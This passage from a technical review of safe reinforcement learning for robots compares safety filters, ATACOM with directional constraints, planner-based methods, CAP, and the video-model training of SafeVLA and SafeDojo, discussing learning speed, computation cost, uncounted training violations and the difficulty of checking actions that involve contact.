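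The correction penalty gives the critic a slope again, because proposals further from the safe set lose more reward. When the filter is inside the policy, reward penalties cannot restore the missing factor, so Markgraf and colleagues tried two other remedies. The first subtracts the squared size of the current correction directly in the policy update, which pulls proposals to the edge of the safe set but no further. The second trains an additional critic to predict future corrections, which can also push proposals into the interior. The second remedy did better on the two balancing tasks and on building energy, where safe behaviour and good performance mostly coincide. The simpler first remedy worked better in the navigation task, where the best route passes close to obstacles.

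A correction penalty can also lower the return. On the pendulum with TD3, the largest weight eliminated the filter's interventions, but the return fell from −11.5 to −45.5. The penalty changed the results most with A2C, which draws its actions at random and has a critic that evaluates only states. The filter's position therefore makes no difference to A2C's updates. Without a penalty, A2C scored −177 on the pendulum and triggered the filter about 170 times per episode. With a penalty weight of 0.5, it scored −25 and triggered the filter less than once per episode, but with a weight of 2 it scored −156.

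*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that aliasing can halt learning, even when the filter is in the environment. If most of the action range is aliased early in training, the critic learns that actions make no difference, and the policy stops changing. Combining a correction penalty with a critic that evaluates the proposed action prevented this on the task of balancing a pole on a cart.

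The SEMDP probably has a mild form of the same problem. If the agent puts its subgoal inside a hazard, all the points on a line from the hazard's centre to its edge have the same nearest safe endpoint, so the agent cannot tell these subgoals apart by their results. But hazards cover only part of the floor, so most subgoals are unaffected.

### Moving along the constraint surface

ATACOM (Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold) restricts actions without projecting them. It constructs a surface from the safety limits and lets the agent choose only motions along that surface. In Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), ATACOM's developers compare this to motion on a sphere, where a point stays on the surface if its velocity is always tangent to it.

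A limit such as "stay on this side of the wall" is an inequality, k(s) ≤ 0, and does not define a surface by itself. ATACOM therefore adds a slack variable μ ≥ 0 and requires

k(s) + μ = 0.

The slack μ is the distance left before the limit. The pairs of s and μ that satisfy the equation form the surface, and any motion along it keeps k(s) at or below zero. μ can change only at a rate proportional to exp(βμ) − 1, which is zero at the limit, so μ never becomes negative. A smaller β makes the robot slow down further from the limit.

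For a robot that drives straight towards or away from a wall, with the agent setting its velocity u, the equations reduce to

executed velocity = u × α/√(1 + α²), where α = exp(βμ) − 1.

With β = 4 per metre, this gives the following fractions of the proposed velocity. The last column shows the new version by Magliano and colleagues.

| Distance from wall | Towards the wall | Away, original ATACOM | Away, directional version |
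|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 m | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.10 m | 44% | 44% | 100% |
| 0.02 m | 8% | 8% | 100% |

In this example, different proposals always lead to different velocities, so ATACOM avoids complete aliasing. But the original version slows the robot as much when it drives away from the wall as when it drives toward it. At a proposed speed of 1 m/s, the robot needs about 0.37 seconds to get from 2 cm to 10 cm away, instead of the 0.08 seconds it would need without the slowdown. An exploring agent that comes close to a limit therefore tends to stay there, and Magliano and colleagues blame this for slow learning, especially at the start of training.

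With their remedy, *directional constraints*, ATACOM calculates which limits the proposed action would bring the robot closer to and applies only those. If the model of the robot and its limits is exact, the safety guarantee stays the same, because the change affects only actions that were already safe.

Magliano and colleagues tested this on the drone task and several versions of air hockey, using SAC and 15 random seeds. Agents with directional constraints learned faster on every task and generally performed better at the end of training. The difference was especially clear with a simulated industrial arm, which hit the puck faster and scored more often with the constraints. SAC without constraints could not learn this task.

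The extra freedom made violations somewhat more frequent than with the original version in the first phase of training. After that, the violation rate was similar or lower, and it stayed close to zero throughout. The industrial arm's faster movements may also have caused small violations, because the model left out the arm's motor torques and low-level controller. When the agent had to learn the limits from data, directional constraints sped up learning in one air hockey task but had no clear effect in another.

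### Fewer trials, more computing time

Filters can speed up learning because the agent spends less time on failures. In Oh and colleagues' Circle task, driving fast near the wall earns a high reward but often ends in a violation, and the agent with the rollout-based filter learned much faster than the others. Learning speed differed little in the Goal task, where the robot can often take a short path to its target without going near an obstacle, so the filter had few failures to prevent.

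In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' drone experiments, agents with filtering and safe resets passed a return of 200 with 2.5 times fewer interactions than the agent without a filter or penalty. They also reached 80% of their final return ten times faster. Compared with the fastest-learning fixed penalty, the best filtered agent needed 1.8 times fewer interactions to pass 200. Safe resets alone also made learning much faster, so not all of the speedup is due to the filter.

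However, each training step took 12 to 15 milliseconds with the filter, about five times as long as the 2.3 milliseconds without it. Reaching a return of 200 therefore took roughly twice as much computing time, despite requiring fewer steps. In the more realistic simulation for the real drone, the simulator was slow, and filtering added only about 2 milliseconds to a step of 14 milliseconds. There, the same reduction in interactions would cut the total time by more than half. Training on hardware would probably benefit too. This filter was designed for 50 commands per second, which leaves 20 milliseconds for each.

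The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. ATACOM needs only simple matrix operations. In Markgraf and colleagues' experiments, differentiating through a projection filter made training 3.5 to 12.5 times slower, with the largest slowdowns on the quadrotor and building tasks.

The SEMDP takes 0.083 seconds on average to choose an action, almost 500 times as long as CPO and the two Lagrangian methods, which take 0.00017 seconds. Nearly all of the SEMDP's time is spent planning. At these speeds, choosing actions for CPO's 60 million training steps would take less than three hours, while planning for the SEMDP's 9 million steps would take up to about 190 hours. The SEMDP's smaller number of steps is therefore unlikely to save time on a simulated robot. On a physical robot, 51 million fewer steps would matter far more, but a planner this slow would limit the robot to about 12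 actions per second.

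## What must be known in advance, and where do violations occur while it is being learned?

A planner or filter blocks a dangerous action before the agent has tried it, so its information about danger cannot come from that agent's violations. Engineers have to write the information down, measure it, or train another network to supply it. Measuring and training can also involve violations, which researchers often omit from their totals for the main training run.

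The table compares what four types of method need. The predictive filter column is based on the quadrotor filter of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, and the learned filter column is based on the work of Oh and colleagues.

| Knowledge | Penalty | SEMDP | Predictive filter | Learned filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as unsafe | Only a cost after each violation | Minimum distance from every obstacle | Limits on position, speed, tilt and rotation | Formula for the distance left before failure |
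| Obstacle positions | Whatever the policy observes | Approximate, from lidar | None in this task | From lidar, or the known position of a wall |
| Dynamics model | None | Smoothness rule and trained follower | Equations of motion and a bound on their error | Simulator for training; the rollout version also needs it in use |
| Safe start | Not required | Outside the margin, moving slowly | State with a valid plan | State in the largest recoverable safe set |
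| Fallback | None | Stay in place | Controller for the terminal set | Trained fallback policy |

A learned filter still depends on a human-written rule that defines failure. In Oh and colleagues' Goal task, the robot fails if it comes within 2 cm of a pillar or wall, and the network learns how to avoid this.

Yang and colleagues argue that having to know the cost rule in advance makes the method only slightly less general, because so many robots have to avoid obstacles. This is convincing for a robot that drives around a room, but less so for one that handles fragile objects, where distance alone does not determine whether an action is safe.

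### Five ways the planner can fail

The SEMDP's safety argument assumes that the planner has the correct locations of the hazards, that it finds a safe path, and that the follower stays on that path. Yang and colleagues list five reasons why a robot might still enter a hazard.

Perception errors undermine the first assumption. Safety Gym's standard lidar divides the robot's surroundings into 16 sectors, each 22.5° wide. If the planner put every object in the middle of its sector, an object 1 m away could be about 0.20 m from its assumed position. At 0.5 m, the error would be at most 0.10 m. Frequent replanning helps because the estimate improves as the robot gets closer.

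**Localisation errors** (mistakes about the robot's own position) have the same effect if the obstacle positions come from a map. They should matter less if the obstacle positions come from the robot's lidar, because the error then shifts the estimated positions of the robot and the obstacles by the same amount.

**Tracking errors** occur when the follower leaves the path. They may explain why the four-legged Ant had the most unsafe steps per episode during deployment (0.48) of the six tasks, since it has to coordinate eight joints to follow a curve. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

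**Gaps between waypoints** can cause a violation even if all three assumptions hold, because the optimizer checks only the waypoints. This is probably the least serious problem. If two waypoints are each 0.5 m from the centre of a hazard with a radius of 0.3 m, they must be at least 0.8 m apart for the straight line between them to touch the hazard.

The lack of a safe path undermines the second assumption. A robot that is already moving too fast to stop has no safe path, however accurate its sensors are.

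The safety margin covers the first four errors together. With a margin of 0.5 m and a hazard radius of 0.3 m, they can total at most 0.2 m. If a perception error of 0.10 m, a tracking error of 0.08 m and a gap error of 0.01 m all pushed the robot towards the hazard, it would stay 0.01 m outside. If the tracking error rose to 0.12 m, the robot would enter the hazard.

### When the model is wrong by more than expected

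A predictive filter replaces this general margin with an explicit bound on the model's error. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured the error in their first simulation by starting the drone in random states, giving it random commands and comparing the result with the model's prediction. The largest error was 0.0205, in a norm that combines errors in position, speed and angle.

The largest error in a sample may not be the largest possible one. Random commands also rarely produce the sustained manoeuvres that a partly trained agent might attempt, so the model could be less accurate for those.

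For the real drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues set the bound at the mean error plus three standard deviations, well below the largest error they measured. A larger bound would have made the filter plan for a wider range of outcomes and stay further from every limit, which might have left it with no valid plan. But even if the error exceeded the smaller bound in only one step in 1,000, this would happen about every 40 seconds at 25 commands per second.

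The same filter also had softened constraints. In general, softening replaces a limit such as x ≤ 1 with

x ≤ 1 + s, where s ≥ 0,

and adds a penalty of as + bs² to the planning objective. If the weight a is large enough, the optimizer exceeds the limit only when no plan within it exists. A purely squared penalty, like the SEMDP's obstacle term at a fixed λ, has no such threshold, because its slope is zero at the limit and a tiny violation costs almost nothing.

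Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used both terms but do not report the weights, so it is unclear whether their filter exceeded limits only when this was unavoidable.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

A planner enforces only the rules its designers gave it. In the box-pushing task, the robot has to stay out of the hazards but may push the box through them at no cost. The environment also measures distance to a hazard from the centre of the robot's body, so the Ant can put a leg into a hazard and still have a cost of zero.

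This makes no difference in a simulator, but it would matter if the hazard were a real hole or chemical spill. A rule for the box would be harder to enforce than the existing one, because the planner would have to predict how the box moves when the robot pushes it.

Penalties have the same weakness, since an agent learns to avoid only the harm it is penalized for. But a penalty can use any signal that arrives after the harm occurs, such as a force sensor reading or a supervisor pressing a stop button, whereas a planner needs a rule that predicts the harm beforehand.

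*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, explains why such rules have to start from specific causes of harm. A robot might damage a cup by gripping it too hard or by reaching for an out-of-date position. A force sensor can detect the first problem, but detecting the second requires checking how old the position estimate is.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis is a method that helps engineers find missing rules. For every command a controller can give, the engineers ask what would happen if the command were absent, unsafe, badly timed, out of order or of the wrong duration. They then trace each dangerous case back to causes such as delayed feedback. The method makes the search more systematic but cannot guarantee that the list of hazards is complete.

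### Violations before the main training run

The SEMDP's follower learns to move in a simulation without obstacles, so this stage avoids hazard violations rather than moving them to an earlier phase. On a physical robot, the same training would require an empty floor. An untrained Ant would probably also fall many times, which can damage it even though the hazard rule does not count falls.

The safety layer that Yang and colleagues tested for comparison first trained its cost model on one million steps of random actions. The model can learn which actions are dangerous only if some of them incur a cost, so this phase must include violations. Yang and colleagues don't report how many occurred.

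If the robot spent 1% of those steps in hazards, it would have had 10,000 violations. Dalal and colleagues also ran 1,000 episodes of random actions per task before getting their original result of zero violations with a safety layer.

Oh and colleagues trained their fallback policy and safety network by reinforcement learning for two million steps, 20 times as many as in their main comparison on the Goal task and 13 times as many as on the Circle task. The safety network learns to distinguish states from which the robot can stay safe from those in which failure is unavoidable, so it needs examples near and beyond the boundary between them.

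The published violation counts cover only the training of the task policies. The zero for the rollout-based filter is therefore correct for that phase, but it is not the total number of failures needed to produce a safe robot. The counts also omit violations from the thresholds that Oh and colleagues tried and rejected for the value-based filter.

All these failures happened in a simulator, so they harmed nothing. Moving violations into simulation is a real benefit if engineers then use the trained filter to protect a physical robot while it learns, as long as the simulator is accurate enough. If the filter has to learn on the physical robot, its violations should be included in the total for training.

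Reusing a filter can still justify the violations that occur while it is being trained. Suppose that training the filter causes 20,000 violations, after which any number of policies can train with it without a violation. If a penalty-based method causes 5,000 violations per policy, the two approaches have the same total after four policies, and the filter has the lower total from the fifth onwards.

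Collecting measurements can also involve violations that go uncounted. For the real-drone experiments, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues fitted the filter's linear model to unfiltered flights by the baseline agents, using simulated flights for training and real flights for the final tests. The filter on the real drone therefore depended on real unfiltered flights, and the researchers do not report how many violations occurred in them.

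### Planning cautiously with a learned model

An agent can also learn a dynamics model during the main training and plan with it from the start. The danger is that the model will be wrong about unfamiliar actions and predict a low cost for something unsafe. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address this by treating uncertainty as an additional cost. Their method, CAP, repeats four steps:

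1. Train the model on all the data so far.
2. Plan with the model, counting the cost of each action as c + κu, where u measures the model's uncertainty about it.
3. Carry out the plan for one episode and record the true total cost, J.
4. Set κ to max(0, κ + α(J − C)), where C is the cost limit and α is a small step size.

The last step has the same form as the update of a Lagrange multiplier, but κ multiplies the uncertainty u instead of the cost, so a high κ makes the agent avoid unfamiliar actions. In a small problem, u can be 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried an action in a given state. At κ = 0.5, this adds 0.25 to the cost of an action the agent has tried 4 times and 0.05 to the cost of one it has tried 100 times.

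Ma and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large uncertainty cost keeps every policy during training within its budget with high probability. The proof covers problems with a finite number of states and actions. For K rounds of training, the required value is

u = √[ |S|/(8n) × ln(4K|S||A|/δ) ],

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The planner multiplies u by the discount factor and by β, a bound on future cost, before adding it to the cost of a step.

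This guarantee is too cautious to be practical, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. They tested CAP on 8 × 8 grids, with 30 rounds of 500 steps each. Assuming four actions per cell, the agent would try each action in each cell about 59 times on average. For δ = 0.05, u would still be about 1.3 at the end of training, although the real cost of a step is never more than 1. The planner might therefore find no acceptable policy.

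The experiment used the adjustable κ instead. Over 100 random grids, no policy exceeded the limit during training, and the final policies were close to optimal. This is good evidence for the practical method, but it does not test the larger penalty in the theorem. The experiment counted a violation only when a policy's expected cost exceeded the limit, so individual unsafe steps could still occur.

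For larger problems, CAP estimates uncertainty with several neural networks. Its planner samples many action sequences and keeps the highest-reward ones that are predicted to meet the limit. If too few are predicted to meet it, the planner keeps the sequences with the lowest cost instead. It then samples new sequences similar to those it kept and repeats the process.

Ma and colleagues tested this version on HalfCheetah with a speed limit and on a racing game in which the agent sees an image of the track and must never skid.

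| Task and method | Training episodes | Episodes over the limit | Final return |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, CAP | 100 | 1.7 | 1,456 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | 108 | 1,437 |
| Car racing, CAP | 200 | 93.3 | 21.7 |
| Car racing, PPO-Lagrangian | 200 | 101.3 | −3.2 |

On HalfCheetah, CAP reached about the same return as PPO-Lagrangian with a tenth of the training and far fewer violations. PPO-Lagrangian had no violations in its first 100 episodes, but only because it had not yet learned to run fast enough to break the limit. In car racing, CAP learned to drive and PPO-Lagrangian did not, but CAP violated the limit in almost half of its episodes and had only slightly fewer violations than PPO-Lagrangian.

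The difference between the tasks probably has much to do with CAP's first data, which it collects by acting randomly. Random actions are safe on HalfCheetah, where their average cost is 53 against a limit of 152. In the racing game, random driving has a cost of 159 per episode against a limit of 0, so the agent has to skid before its model can predict skidding, just as a penalty-based agent does.

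Other methods avoid this problem by starting with more knowledge. Oh and colleagues note that safe methods with learned models generally need a rough dynamics model and an initial safe region with a backup controller. The agent then gathers data inside this region and expands it as the model improves. These methods usually guarantee safety only with high probability. Many estimate uncertainty with Gaussian processes, a statistical technique that requires a lot of computation when there are many variables or large amounts of data.

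### Moving trial and error into a video model

Vision-language-action models are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into robot movements. They receive no list of obstacle positions, so they have to recognise danger from the images.

SafeVLA, introduced in 2025, trains vision-language-action models with a cost budget and an adjustable Lagrange multiplier, in scenes designed to contain many different risks. Gao and colleagues report that it lowered cumulative safety costs while maintaining task success, and that some of the behaviour transferred to a real robot. They caution that these results cover only the hazards in the tests. Like other penalty-based methods, SafeVLA requires collisions during training.

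*SafeDojo* (2026) keeps the multiplier but trains the policy in a learned video model, so the collisions during this training are simulated. The video model generates the next eight frames from an image and a sequence of eight movements. One network estimates from each frame whether the robot has completed the task, and another predicts the probability that each movement will cause a collision. For each starting image, the policy tries 16 simulated sequences. Training then makes sequences with above-average reward more likely and those with above-average predicted cost less likely, with the multiplier setting the weight of cost relative to reward.

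The video model and the collision network need examples of collisions, real or simulated. For each group of four tasks, SafeDojo used 750 simulated runs with collisions and 750 without. The imagined training that followed added no collisions, and the data from the real robot contained none. One SafeVLA model had 4,282 unsafe runs while training on one group of tasks, 5.7 times as many as SafeDojo's 750. SafeDojo therefore reduced simulated collisions and moved them to an earlier phase. SafeDojo reports both counts.

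The table gives average results on the benchmark's first level, which has obstacles near the target object. The developers added AEGIS, a filter based on control barrier functions, to the basic model only for testing. The last column averages the published figures for the 16 tasks.

| Method | Task completed | Completed without a collision | All episodes without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 52.1% | 39.0% | 63.9% |
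| Basic model with AEGIS | 32.4% | 28.5% | 81.5% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 72.8% |

SafeDojo completed the most tasks without a collision, mainly because it completed more tasks overall. It avoided collisions only slightly more often than SafeVLA and collided in more than a quarter of all episodes. When obstacles were in positions absent from training, SafeVLA avoided collisions slightly more often (75.9% of episodes, compared with 73.8% for SafeDojo).

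The filter avoided the most collisions but greatly reduced task success, perhaps partly because the basic model had not trained with it. *SafeDojo* also says such filters are difficult to use because they need precise geometric models and camera calibration, which are hard to provide in unfamiliar surroundings.

In 50 trials on real robot arms, SafeDojo completed 76% of the tasks and 70% without touching the obstacle, compared with 40% and 36% for SafeVLA. These results suggest that imagined training can transfer to hardware, although each task had only ten trials per method.

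The approach also depends on how accurately it predicts costs. For one selected policy, the average predicted cost was 0.101, below the budget of 0.2, but the developers acknowledge that this does not show that the real robot meets its constraint. Errors in the video accumulate over long sequences, and the collision network learned only whether contact occurred, not how hard it was.

### Why contact makes safe actions harder to check

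A robot that drives among obstacles can follow the rule "do not touch anything." A robot arm picking up a cup needs a more complicated rule, because some contact is necessary and whether contact does damage depends on the force.

In a simple model of a collision, the peak force is

F = v√(mk),

where v is the speed of impact, m is the effective moving mass and k is the stiffness of the contact. At 0.25 m/s, with a mass of 5 kg and a stiffness of 20,000 N/m, the force is about 79 N. If the object is four times as stiff, the force doubles to 158 N. A camera may show the object's shape and position accurately without revealing its stiffness.

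The robot also has to predict what the object does after contact. A box that leaves the gripper at 0.5 m/s slides about 2 cm on a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.6, and more than 6 cm if the coefficient is 0.2. If the friction is unknown, a filter must allow for the longer distance, and for the possibility that the box turns or tips over. A filter that allows for every plausible outcome may reject the pushes needed to complete the task.

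Objects also make the recoverable safe set harder to compute. A box on a flat floor has two position coordinates, an angle and three corresponding speeds. These six variables reach the practical limit of the exact method that Oh and colleagues describe, before the calculation includes the robot or a second object.

Finally, stopping may not be a safe fallback. A robot arm that stops while tilting a full cup can spill it, and one that opens its gripper drops the cup. Gao and colleagues point out that putting the cup down requires a free surface within reach and a safe way to get there. They also note that shielding's guarantees depend on how accurately its simplified model represents the real system, which is especially hard to ensure when the task involves contact.

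The SEMDP avoids most of these problems by leaving the box out of its safety check. This works because a bad push in the benchmark wastes time but doesn't violate any rule. If the box contained glass, the agent would have to learn which pushes break the glass, or the designers would have to supply a model that predicts which ones do.
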